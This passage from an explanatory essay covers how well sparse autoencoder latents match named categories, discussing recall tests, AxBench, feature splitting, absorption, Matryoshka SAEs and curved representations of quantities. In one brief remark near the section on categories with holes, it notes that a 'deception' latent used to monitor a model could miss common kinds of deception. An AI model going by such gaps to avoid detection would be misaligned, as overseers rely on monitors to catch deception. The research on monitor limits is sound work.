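These four latents were also hand-picked because they had straightforward interpretations. Randomly chosen latents were rated significantly higher than neurons in the preceding layer, which is good evidence that SAEs improve on neurons but doesn't show that a typical latent is as clean as these four. The researchers also found that setting weak firings to zero can raise precision without adding much to the SAE's reconstruction error, which makes it easier to justify including a threshold in a latent's name.

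Ratings like these measure only precision, because the rater never sees text on which the latent does not fire. Templeton and colleagues did what they called a basic check of recall, using the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The bridge latent had the highest average strength of any latent on every sentence. This is impressive for an SAE trained only to reconstruct activations, but the sentences were few and all plainly about the bridge. The researchers said they found recall harder to measure, partly because it is difficult to produce text about a concept without bias.

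Templeton and colleagues used a more demanding test of precision for a code-error latent, with near misses instead of random text. The latent fired on a misspelt variable name in Python and on similar bugs in two other programming languages, but not on typos in English prose. It also fired on division by zero, so "typos in code" would be too narrow a name. Random text would almost never have tested either boundary. They concluded that the latent represents a broad variety of code errors, and suspected that many other latents cover further kinds of error.

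### Testing recall with newly written text

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used text written by a language model to measure recall for thousands of latents. For each latent, they collected 15 snippets of text that activate it, 10 of them from its strongest activations. They showed these to GPT-4.1 mini, which wrote 10 new texts with the same properties. If the snippets all mention watermelon, for example, the new texts should too. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

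GPT-4.1 mini received no description of the latent. In early trials, adding an automated description made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because the descriptions were sometimes too general. Leaving them out also makes a low score easier to interpret, because a badly worded description can't have caused it. A latent can fail this test even if its category has no name, as long as people can judge whether a new text resembles the old ones.

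The main test used an SAE with about a million latents, trained on layer 12 of Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B. Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 whose automated label scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, including 23 at 0.2 or lower. Across all the latents tested, the correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

With 10 texts per latent, some low scores will be due to chance. A latent that fires on 80 percent of such texts has about a 3 percent chance of scoring 0.5 or lower. If all 1,347 latents were like that, chance alone would produce about 44 such scores, but almost none at 0.2 or lower. The 23 latents that scored this low therefore almost certainly miss most of the texts that look like their own top examples. They make up under 2 percent of the total, but their label scores don't distinguish them from the others.

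Tian and colleagues tested whether generated texts that failed to activate a latent really belonged to its category. They chose latents with high label scores and had people compare texts with each latent's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. Annotators rated 79 percent of the generated texts that had failed to activate their latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 percent of texts that had activated it. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts as unrelated. The blinding is important because at least one of the researchers helped with the annotation, but the results make it hard to argue that the failed texts fell outside the category.

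Recall also fell as dictionaries grew, from an average sensitivity of 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents to 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Smaller SAEs of seven designs, trained on two language models, showed the same trend. Feature absorption probably accounts for part of the decline, since a larger dictionary has more specific latents. SAEs that allowed more latents to be active at once had somewhat higher sensitivity.

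These averages are probably better than they would be across all latents. The researchers left out any latent with fewer than 15 activating snippets in 2 million tokens, and any latent that stopped firing on more than a tenth of its snippets once they were cut to about 20 tokens. The filters removed 79 percent of latents from the million-latent SAEs, so the results describe latents that fire more often and are probably simpler.

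The test also inherits the bias of top examples. If a bird latent's snippets all mention songbirds, the new texts will too, and the test will never include penguins. A perfect score means that the latent fires reliably on texts like those already known to activate it, but the category people have in mind may be wider.

### From a label back to a latent: AxBench

A stricter approach is to test each label as literally written. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) took 500 automated descriptions of latents from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue, and built a labelled test for each one. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) gives examples of these descriptions, including "biographical information about a person" and "terms related to root in mathematical contexts".

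The positive texts for each concept are answers that GPT-4o mini wrote to various instructions, working the concept into each answer. The ordinary negative texts are answers that the model under study gave to instructions chosen without regard to the concept. The test set also includes hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For mathematical roots, a hard negative could be a text about tree roots. According to Rumbelow, each concept has 72 positive and 72 negative texts for training, and 36 of each for testing.

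A detector gives each text a score, which should be higher if the concept is present. The benchmark measures how well these scores separate positive from negative texts by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. With 36 texts of each kind there are 1,296 pairs, so an AUROC of 0.755 means the detector ranks about 978 of them correctly.

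The table shows average results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, the version of the model trained to follow instructions.

| Detector | What it uses the labelled texts for | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The latent paired with the concept | nothing | 0.755 |
| The best latent in the same SAE | choosing the latent | 0.911 |
| A language model asked to rate the concept's presence | nothing | 0.921 |
| A classifier that only counts words | fitting a weight for each word | 0.931 |
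| A linear probe | fitting a direction | 0.946 |

A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations, here a single direction in activation space. Wu and colleagues also tested another layer of this model and two layers of a larger one, and the paired latent did even worse in all three. Its average over all four settings was 0.695, compared with 0.917 for the best latent and 0.940 for the probe.

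For a detector with a yes-or-no output, AUROC is (1 + recall − false firing rate)/2. A latent would therefore score 0.755 if it fired on 51 percent of the positive texts and none of the negative ones. But 0.755 is an average over 500 concepts, so it could also arise if about half of the latents separated their texts perfectly and the other half did no better than chance. How far to trust a label depends heavily on which of these is true, and the average alone doesn't show which.

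AUROC also does not depend on the base rate. The latent from the worked example, with 90 percent recall and 47 percent precision, would have an AUROC of about 0.95, slightly higher than the probe's. Wu and colleagues therefore added 3,600 negative texts per concept, so that only about 1 percent of the texts were positive, and compared the detectors' best F1 scores. The ranking of the methods changed little, and the SAE latents still did poorly. Even 1 percent is much higher than the 0.13 percent for Arabic script, which makes high precision easier to reach.

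### What the gaps say about labels

The paired latent scores 0.191 below the probe, and using the best latent instead closes 0.156 of that gap. Both latents come from the same SAE and take the same activations as input, so neither the model nor the dictionary can explain the difference between them. In many cases the description evidently fits another latent better than the one it was written for.

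The remaining 0.035 comes from having to use a single ready-made latent. Some concepts may be spread over several latents, and some may have none of their own. Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60 percent of London's boroughs in their largest SAE, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. Wu and colleagues also had to use an SAE trained on the base version of the smaller Gemma model, which put it at a disadvantage, because none trained on the instruction-following version was available.

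Rumbelow reports 0.937 with a group of similar activations instead of a latent, so the limit isn't specific to a learned direction. The word counter's 0.931 is a better reason for caution about all the high scores. The counter has no access to the model's activations, so vocabulary alone must be enough to identify most of these concepts, at least in texts written by GPT-4o mini. Wu and colleagues note that it exploits statistical biases in generated text. A latent chosen from about 16,000 candidates for its score on such texts may respond to the same biases, and the held-out texts wouldn't reveal this because they come from the same generator.

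The choice of concepts also matters. According to *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), 20 percent of the 500 concepts are about programming and the web, 7 percent are about science, and none is a writing system or a language. The benchmark therefore includes nothing comparable to the Arabic-script latent, the best-documented early success.

Wu and colleagues attribute part of the paired latents' low scores to the labels, which tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract properties. Suppose a latent fires on birth dates in brackets, and an automated labeller calls it "biographical information about a person". GPT-4o mini then writes short biographies, many of them without a bracketed date. The latent misses most of them and gets a low score, even if it fires on all and only the bracketed birth dates. Templeton and colleagues had warned in 2024 that a latent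 tracking something narrower than its description wouldn't respond reliably to text chosen to fit the description.

I think this reply is correct about what a low score can prove, and the recall tests somewhat support it. Tian and colleagues found average sensitivities above 0.85 when they tested latents without relying on descriptions of them. The comparison is loose because they used a different layer, filtered out most of the latents and didn't test for false firings.

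But the reply only shows that a latent might have a category that nobody has yet described. The 0.911 isn't evidence that this one does, because it belongs to a different latent. It shows that most of the 500 concepts have a latent that fits them fairly well, but the dispute is about whether every latent has a concept that fits it. Settling this for the birth-date latent would require a better description and a new test of the same latent on fresh text, including near misses such as other dates in brackets. Each new description that fails makes it less likely that the latent has a category.

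Peng and colleagues accept the benchmark's finding that SAEs do worse than simpler methods at detecting a concept chosen in advance, and they cite a study by Kantamneni and colleagues that found the same on 113 classification tasks. A probe on the original activation has an advantage because an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information than the activation it came from. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are useful because they can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as a theme in news headlines that predicts how many people click on them.

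Modest recall is enough when a latent only has to suggest a hypothesis. A researcher who notices a latent for headlines about protests can label the headlines for protest directly, test whether the theme predicts clicks, and then ignore the latent. Modest recall is a problem for someone who uses a "harmful requests" latent to count harmful requests, because the count omits every request the latent misses.

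## What happens when categories are nested

Missed members sometimes have a systematic cause. Many categories lie inside broader ones. Every robin is a bird, every comma is a punctuation mark, and every occurrence of the word "short" starts with S. An SAE has to describe both levels, and its sparsity penalty pushes it to use as few active latents as possible. A broad latent may therefore split into narrower ones, or it may still activate on most members of its category but miss a few for no obvious reason.

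### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues noticed the break-up when they compared SAEs of several sizes, and called it feature splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) describe two of their examples in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Small dictionaries had a latent for mathematical text in general, while larger ones had latents for particular kinds of mathematics. A latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text.

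*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks. Suppose the three marks are equally common, and the activation at each mark is the sum of a "punctuation" direction and a direction for that mark. Also suppose that all four directions are perpendicular to each other and have length 1.

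- *One latent.* Its most accurate contribution is the average of the three activations, which leaves a squared error of ⅔ at every mark. It fires on all punctuation.
- *Three latents.* One can point along "punctuation plus comma", and the others along the matching sums for full stops and question marks. The error drops to zero, with one latent still active at each mark. No latent fires on all punctuation any more.
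- *Four latents.* The SAE could now have one latent for punctuation and one for each mark, which is how most people would describe the data. But two latents would then be active at every mark, for a penalty of 2λ instead of about 1.41λ. Training favours keeping the three narrow latents and using the fourth for something else.

The comma latent detects commas well, but as a detector of punctuation it has a recall of one third. A researcher who trained the one-latent SAE would report that the model has a category of punctuation, while one who trained the three-latent SAE on the same activations would report three smaller categories. How fine the categories are depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses.

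Splitting does little harm if people can recognise the pieces. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an SAE with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". Anyone who wants all the tokens that start with either form can combine the two firing sets. To detect such splits, they trained a probe on the single best latent, then on the best two, and so on, and counted a split whenever an extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. Adding the second latent clearly raised F1 for L but barely changed it for N.

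### How absorption lowers the loss

Suppose the punctuation data also contain semicolons and brackets, which are too rare to get their own latents. A general punctuation latent is still useful for those marks, and it can fire on all punctuation except commas, full stops and question marks. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, because the narrow latents have absorbed the general direction.

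Their main example is the word "short". Let $g$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ the direction for "short", again perpendicular and of length 1. Ignoring everything else in the activations, the activation at "snake" is $g$ and the activation at "short" is $g + s$. Since "short" always starts with S, $s$ never occurs without $g$. Both SAEs in this table reconstruct both activations perfectly.

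| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| General latent, encoder weights | $g$ | $g - s$ |
| General latent, decoder direction | $g$ | $g$ |
| Specific latent, encoder weights | $s$ | $\sqrt{2}\,s$ |
| Specific latent, decoder direction | $s$ | $(g + s)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Strengths at "snake" (general, specific) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Strengths at "short" (general, specific) | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Active latents at "short" | 2 | 1 |
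| Penalty at "short" | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The encoder weights $g - s$ create the hole. They give "snake" a score of 1, but they give "short" a score of $(g - s)\cdot(g + s) = 1 - 1 = 0$, so the general latent doesn't fire on it. The general latent now fires on every word that starts with S except "short". The specific latent still fires only on "short", but it now adds the S direction as well. You can't tell any of this from the general latent's decoder direction, which is still exactly $g$.

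Because "short" implies S, the SAE can merge the directions without using any extra latents. If the "short" direction sometimes occurred without the S direction, the merged latent would add an unwanted $g$ in those cases, and the SAE would need another latent to avoid the error.

Chanin and colleagues also prove that each small step towards absorption lowers the loss. They move a fraction $\delta$ of $g$ into the specific latent, so that the general latent has encoder weights $g - \delta s$ and the specific latent adds $s + \delta g$. The reconstruction stays perfect for every $\delta$ from 0 to 1. If the penalty takes the length of decoder directions into account, as it did for Templeton and colleagues, its value at "short" is

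$$\lambda\left[(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\,\right],$$

which falls steadily from 2λ to 1.41λ. In the published proof it falls from 2λ to λ, because that version doesn't charge for the greater length of the merged direction, but the conclusion is the same. Gradient descent can go from separate latents to full absorption without passing through anything worse. The proof covers only this family of solutions, so it doesn't guarantee that training ends there.

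In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues built artificial activations from four features with perpendicular directions and trained an SAE with four latents on them. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. The researchers then changed one feature, present in 5 percent of inputs, so that it occurred only together with a more general feature, present in 25 percent. The general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present. It therefore fired on 20 percent of inputs instead of 25, which gave it a recall of 80 percent and a precision of 100 percent. The SAE still recovered the two features that remained independent.

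Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied a little between inputs, the merged latent couldn't match every proportion of $g$ to $s$, so the general latent supplied the rest. The general latent fired at 1.00 when its feature occurred alone at full strength, but only at 0.22 when the specific feature was also present. When the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75, the general latent didn't fire at all. This complicates the advice to ignore weak firings, because some may come from members of the category for which absorption has weakened the latent's response.

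### Testing absorption with first letters

To look for absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a token as the general category, because its members are never in doubt. Their prompts give Gemma 2 2B a few examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and then ask for the first letter of another word, such as "dog". They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the word being asked about, using 80 percent of the tokens for training and the rest for testing. If the probe identifies the letter and the SAE's latent doesn't, the latent missed information that was in the activation.

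For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe, using a public collection of SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. None of these SAEs did as well as the probes. In SAEs that keep few latents active per token, the letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall, while in those that keep many active, they tended to have low precision and high recall.

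One latent in layer 3 looked like a good detector of tokens that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most of them but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction was only about a fifth as similar to the S probe's direction as the first latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

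The researchers then tested whether the model used that S component to spell the word. They removed the "short" latent's contribution and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. The effect was far larger than for any other latent. When they repeated the test after removing the S direction from the "short" latent, the effect was no longer significant. This is strong evidence for absorption in this one case, because it rules out other reasons the "short" latent might have mattered.

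To count such cases automatically, they applied the same reasoning to every letter:

1. Find the main latents for the letter, including any that result from splitting.
2. Collect the tokens on which the probe is right and none of the main latents fires.
3. For each of these tokens, estimate how much each active latent contributes to the correct answer.
4. Count an absorption if the most important latent points at least slightly along the probe direction (a cosine above 0.025) and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

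The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of tokens the probe gets right. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity, and showed no obvious pattern across layers. TopK SAEs also showed absorption, even though they have no penalty on activation strength, because merging two directions frees one of the K places for another latent.

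These rates are probably too low. The rule doesn't count partial absorption or cases where several latents share the missing direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to the end of the prompt, so removing latents at the word has little effect. The rate also counts each token once, but a latent that fails to fire on "short" misses more of ordinary text than one that fails to fire on a rare word. The share of running text that a latent misses could therefore be quite different from the rate.

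### A measure that includes partial absorption

Karvonen and colleagues address the first two problems with a measure that doesn't depend on the model's answer. For each token that the probe gets right, they calculate how much of the probe's direction comes from the main latents and how much from all the others. The score is

$$\frac{\text{amount from other latents}}{\text{amount from other latents} + \text{amount from main latents}}.$$

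Suppose the S latent fires weakly on "short" and adds 2 units of the S direction, while other latents add a total of 6 units. The score for this token is 6/8, or 0.75. If the main latents supply all of the S direction in the activation, the score is 0.

This measure works at every layer and captures cases where several latents each carry a little of the S direction. But it can overcount absorption, whereas the original measure can undercount it. With the benchmark's settings, any latent that adds even a small amount of the S direction counts as absorbing, so interference between similar directions can raise the score. Because the measure omits the removal test, it also doesn't show that the model uses what the other latents contribute. The two measures are most convincing where they agree, and both find that absorption is worse in larger and sparser SAEs.

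In the benchmark's comparison of seven SAE designs, absorption got worse as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, though only slightly for the Matryoshka SAE. Scores for automated descriptions generally rose over the same range, probably because narrow latents are easy to describe and the test rarely includes members of a category that the latent misses.

### No dictionary size gives a final list

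A small dictionary might be safer if splitting and absorption get worse with size. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents between SAEs, a method they call stitching. They used eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

The researchers compared each latent's decoder direction with every decoder direction in the next smaller SAE. In the GPT-2 SAEs, adding a latent with no counterpart above a cosine similarity of 0.7 usually improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction. They call these latents novel. Adding a latent with a closer counterpart usually made the reconstruction worse because the smaller SAE then added the same information twice, so these latents had to replace their counterparts instead.

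In a comparison of SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger SAE's latents were dissimilar to every latent in the smaller one. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's average squared error was 2.70 on inputs where this latent was off and 3.29 where it was on. The larger SAE's error rose by only half as much. So the smaller SAE was missing part of what the activations contained, rather than representing "make sure" as part of a broader category. Small SAEs avoid some splitting, but they leave out some of the information in the activations.

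The larger dictionaries have a different fault, which is that some of their latents seem to be combinations, since each resembles several latents in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues therefore trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the SAE with 49,152 latents. It represents each direction as a sum of about four of 2,304 smaller parts. The meta-SAE split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The parts of the rugby latent included sports, Ireland and words starting with R.

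Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o mini picked the right latent out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. But the meta-SAE's combinations of parts explained only 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives canonical units, meaning a unique and complete list of units that can't be broken down further. They advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task. Their experiments cover two fairly small models and no very large SAEs. But the error on GPT-2 was still falling at the largest size they tested, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with twice as many, so there was no obvious size at which to stop.

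A latent can match a category even if its direction can be broken into parts. "Bachelor" combines "unmarried" and "man" and is still a good category. If the Einstein latent fires on all and only the mentions of Einstein, its name is accurate, whatever parts its direction contains. But those parts are a reason not to treat a dictionary as an inventory of the model's categories. Einstein's direction also includes the capital E, which may explain some of the cases where an E latent fails to fire on a member of its category.

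### Matryoshka SAEs

These faults may come from the training objective, in which case a better one would remove them. Matryoshka SAEs are the best-tested attempt at this. They contain nested dictionaries, each made up of the previous one plus more latents. Martin-Linares and Ling explain that training minimizes the sum of the dictionaries' reconstruction errors, so the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activation as well as it can by itself.

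As a result, absorption raises the loss. Suppose the S latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "short" latent is only in a larger one. If the S latent fires on "short" at strength 1, the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 1, and if it doesn't fire, the error is 2. Absorption would add 1 to the loss while reducing the penalty by only 0.59λ, or about 0.03 when λ is 0.05. This protects against absorption only if the general latent enters earlier than the specific one. If both enter at the same stage, every nested dictionary contains both or neither, and merging them still lowers the loss.

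Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs had the least absorption of the seven designs at the usual levels of sparsity, and did best on several tests of whether separate concepts have separate latents. They reconstructed activations less accurately than TopK SAEs with the same number of active latents, and their advantage often disappeared when more than 200 latents were active per token. These comparisons come mainly from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. In a much smaller model, Matryoshka SAEs showed no advantage in removing unwanted correlations.

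Martin-Linares and Ling add that computing several reconstructions makes training more expensive, and that many Matryoshka latents are still redundant or hard to interpret. They try to find a stable core of latents by training repeatedly. After each run, they take the latents in the smallest dictionary and keep the smallest set that accounts for 90 percent of the estimated influence on the model's next-token predictions. They then copy these latents' encoder weights into a new SAE, freeze them and train everything else again. After seven rounds, 197 latents had been kept in both of the last two selections.

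Influence on the model is a better reason to keep a latent than reconstruction alone. But each round reuses the frozen weights from the previous one, so a surviving latent has remained useful without the SAE having to find it again. The 197 latents are therefore weaker evidence for natural units than 197 independent rediscoveries would be.

### Whether SAEs learn meaningful hierarchies

Less absorption doesn't yet mean that the latents form a sensible hierarchy. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, compare six kinds of SAE on images, using activations from CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma-4 E2B. They set out what a hierarchy of latents should look like:

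- The parent should be more general than the child, and children of the same parent should resemble one another.
- The parent should fire whenever the child does, and usually at least as strongly.
- When the parent fires, some child usually should too, and their strengths should rise together.

Most of these SAEs have no explicit hierarchy, so the researchers construct one. They link two latents as parent and child if at least 90 percent of the child's total activation occurs while the parent is active. They then remove very small groups, latents with very many children, and redundant links. The table shows averages for four of the SAE types, each with about 6,100 latents. Unexplained variance is the share of the activations' variance that each type fails to reconstruct.

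| SAE type | Latents in the CLIP hierarchy | At the third level or deeper | Unexplained variance, CLIP | Unexplained variance, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 80 | 11.0% | 20.3% |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 2 | 10.7% | 22.2% |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 1,147 | 11.2% | 23.2% |
| H-SAE, hierarchy built in | 6,137 | 0 | 11.5% | 26.5% |

Some latents in an ordinary TopK SAE already form sensible groups, though mostly in two levels. Nesting the dictionary sizes, as in the Matryoshka SAEs of the language-model benchmark, made parent and child latents fire together more consistently. But the hierarchy was smaller, and its parents were hardly more general than their children.

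The other Matryoshka design nests sparsity levels instead. The SAE has to reconstruct the activation from its 64 strongest latents, then from its 128 strongest, and so on. This design produced the only deep hierarchy. One branch puts several kinds of bird under "birds", and roosters, hens and eggs under "chicken". The same branch also puts angels under "birds", presumably because of their wings. Another branch groups swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables under "pool". The researchers attribute this to CLIP's training on captions, which use the same word for all three.

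Some of this depth may come from duplicate latents that the method has arranged into levels. For about 1,700 of its latents on CLIP, more than half of the inputs that activate either the latent or its nearest sibling activate both.

H-SAE has the opposite problem. Its design gives each of 361 parents 16 children, so parents and children fire together reliably, but many of the children have no clear meaning. One parent responds to kitchens and living rooms, but its children have no visible connection to either. Forcing latents into a tree is evidently not enough to make the tree meaningful. The measure of generality seems sound, because it ranked parent and child correctly for 94 percent of links in the human-made ImageNet hierarchy.

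The method used to build the hierarchies also misses the worst absorption. If a bird latent never fires on robins because a robin latent has absorbed its direction, the pair fails the 90 percent requirement and the method doesn't link them. The study therefore doesn't show how many parent latents fail to fire on a subcategory for this reason.

Even among the pairs that passed, Grandien and colleagues found what they call soft absorption, where the parent fires more weakly as the child fires more strongly. Parent and child strengths were positively correlated on average, but every type of SAE had a substantial number of groups with a negative correlation. A single weak parent isn't necessarily a mistake, since a model can be more confident that something is an egg than that it came from a chicken. A consistent negative correlation is harder to explain this way, and resembles the partial absorption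 in the toy experiment. The Matryoshka designs reduced complete absorption but not soft absorption. Grandien and colleagues suggest that an SAE with more active latents and consistent parents might be more useful than a sparser one whose parents are inconsistent.

### Categories with holes

The S latent from layer 3 arguably corresponds to a category, since it fires on most tokens that start with S and its direction is close to the probe's. But it doesn't fire on "short", so its firing set isn't "starts with S", and it is hard to find another description that fits. The missing words have nothing in common except that the dictionary contains other latents for them. "Starts with S, unless a more specific latent has absorbed the S direction" is accurate, but it refers to the SAE, so it isn't an independent description. Like the box marked "other" on a form, the set is defined by what the other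 latents leave out, so adding a latent can change it.

A latent for a broad category may also miss the category's most common members. A dictionary is more likely to have a separate latent for robins than for an obscure seabird, because robins appear in more text and reducing the error on them lowers the loss more. A bird latent could then fire on the seabird but not on the robin. Rosch's prototype theory would lead you to expect the opposite, and testing a few unusual birds wouldn't reveal the problem. A test of recall should therefore check the most common members of a category one by one.

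Researchers can sometimes repair the category. Every "short" starts with S, so adding the "short" latent's firing set to the S latent's can't introduce false members. Combining the S latent's firing set with that of every latent that has absorbed its direction would recover "starts with S" completely, but those latents are hard to find. Chanin and colleagues used a probe trained on labelled first letters, but such a probe is already a better detector than the latent. They suggest that a mismatch between a latent's encoder and decoder might reveal absorption without labels, but warn that mismatches can have other causes.

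Without a repair, the S latent firing means that a token probably starts with S, but the token may also start with S when the latent doesn't fire. Chanin and colleagues are most concerned about uses that rely on a latent not firing, such as monitoring a model for bias or deceptive behaviour. A "deception" latent could fire only on deception and still miss a common kind that has its own latent.

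## Features for quantities, cycles and constant signals

The category "starts with S" has definite members, even if an SAE's latent misses some of them, but temperature, age, hue and the time of day vary continuously. If an SAE represents one of these quantities with latents that switch on and off, it has to impose cut-offs, which can easily look like the boundaries of categories.

### Curved shapes in activation space

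Activations often have a more complicated structure than a single direction, which would be the simplest way to represent a quantity such as temperature, with hotter things further along it. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that activations for the days of the week lie roughly on a circle. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, gave Meta's Llama 3.1 8B sentences that differ mainly in one value, such as the number in "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside". Days again formed a circle, years a helix, and colours a kind of bowl with hue running around it. In every case, neighbouring points had similar meanings.

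Researchers call such a shape a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues admit the word is "partly hope", because nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

When temperature is represented along a straight line, no ReLU latent can fire only on lukewarm things. A latent can do so if the line bends, because a flat boundary can then separate the middle values from the rest.

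### Seven latents on a circle

Suppose a model represents the time of day as an angle $\theta$ on a circle of radius 1, so that an hour is 15 degrees, and that texts mention all times equally often. An SAE has seven latents for it, with centres $\phi_i$ spaced 360/7 or about 51.4 degrees apart. Their strengths are

$$f_i(\theta) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\cos(\theta - \phi_i) - \cos 30°).$$

Each latent fires within 30 degrees of its centre, so it covers 60 degrees, or four hours. The centres are 51.4 degrees apart, so neighbouring latents overlap by 8.6 degrees, or about 34 minutes. The latent centred on 8 a.m. fires from 6 to 10 a.m., and the next fires from about 9:26 a.m. to 1:26 p.m.

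Anyone who read their top examples would call the first latent "morning" and the second "around midday". The SAE would reconstruct the activations equally well if all seven centres were shifted an hour later. The "morning" latent would then fire from 7 to 11 a.m., although nothing in the model had changed. The original "morning" latent doesn't measure the time either, because it fires equally strongly at 7 and 9 a.m.

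### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues model an activation as a sum of points, one from each of a few manifolds. A manifold $M$ takes up some number $k$ of dimensions, which is two for a circle even though a single angle fixes each point. They say that an SAE captures $M$ at precision $\varepsilon$ if there is a fixed group $S$ of at most $k$ latents for which

$$\Big\|x - \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x)\, d_i\Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ on } M.$$

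Ideally, all the latents in the group fire at every point, and their strengths work as coordinates. In a group that captured the clock, every latent would fire on roughly any mention of a time, and only the strengths would indicate which time.

The alternative is tiling, where different latents cover different stretches. In shattering, the clean form of tiling, the stretches hardly overlap, as on the clock. In dilution, several latents fire at each point, some covering broad stretches and some narrow ones, and the total number of latents is far larger than $k$.

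Bhalla and colleagues prove that capture follows if the reconstruction is accurate, $k$ latents span exactly the right dimensions, and no two latents in the dictionary are too similar. For a circle, the cosine between any two must be below 1/3. Feature splitting alone could break this condition, since the "punctuation plus comma" and "punctuation plus full stop" directions have a cosine of 1/2. The proof also replaces the trained encoder with an idealised search, and it doesn't show that training will find the right group of latents.

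The sparsity penalty discourages this. Suppose the activation for a time is its point on the circle plus a perpendicular vector of length 1 that represents "mentions a time". Three latents can capture every such activation if their directions point towards the corners of a triangle drawn around the circle. The table compares these three with latents that each point directly at a particular time, assuming that only the latent nearest to the input's time fires. As in the toy SAE, λ is 0.05.

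| Latents for the clock | Active at once | Average squared error | Average penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, capturing the circle | 3 | 0 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 7 tiles | 1 | 0.065 | 0.070 | 0.135 |
| 14 tiles | 1 | 0.017 | 0.070 | 0.087 |

Seven tiles are too coarse to beat capture, but 14 tiles beat it. Trained SAEs behave similarly. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that ReLU SAEs trained on points of a circle could slightly lower their loss by tiling the circle with more latents that fire less often. The number of "times of day" an SAE appears to find may therefore depend on how many latents are available to represent them.

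Bhalla and colleagues tested the theory on artificial activations with 128 numbers each. They built 48 shapes, six each of eight types: circles, spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They scaled the shapes to the same typical size. Each activation was the sum of random points from four of the shapes, plus a tiny amount of noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on 2 million of these activations, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to be active at once. For each shape, they then kept only a few well-chosen latents and measured how much of the shape's variance these explained.

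The score peaked when about four latents were active. Unrelated shapes shared latents when fewer were active, and many redundant latents fired at each point (dilution) when more were.

The peak at four is hard to reconcile with the idea that whole groups fire together. These shapes take up 2.6 dimensions on average, so four complete groups would need about 10 active latents. The firing patterns separated the shapes most cleanly with about 8 to 16 active latents, which fits the idea better.

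On Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers trained five kinds of SAE with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents and found dilution. The variance explained kept rising as they added latents well beyond each shape's dimension, and then levelled off. Among the latents that responded to calendar years, some fired on every tenth year, following the last digit, and others followed the decade. A latent that responds to a quantity can therefore still match a category that people can state, such as "years ending in 7".

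Temperature is a harder case. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the work by the interpretability company Goodfire, shows a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" at one end of the scale and one for extreme heat at the other. Both labels seem accurate for the ends, but they don't define where cold weather stops.

### Testing whether a boundary is real

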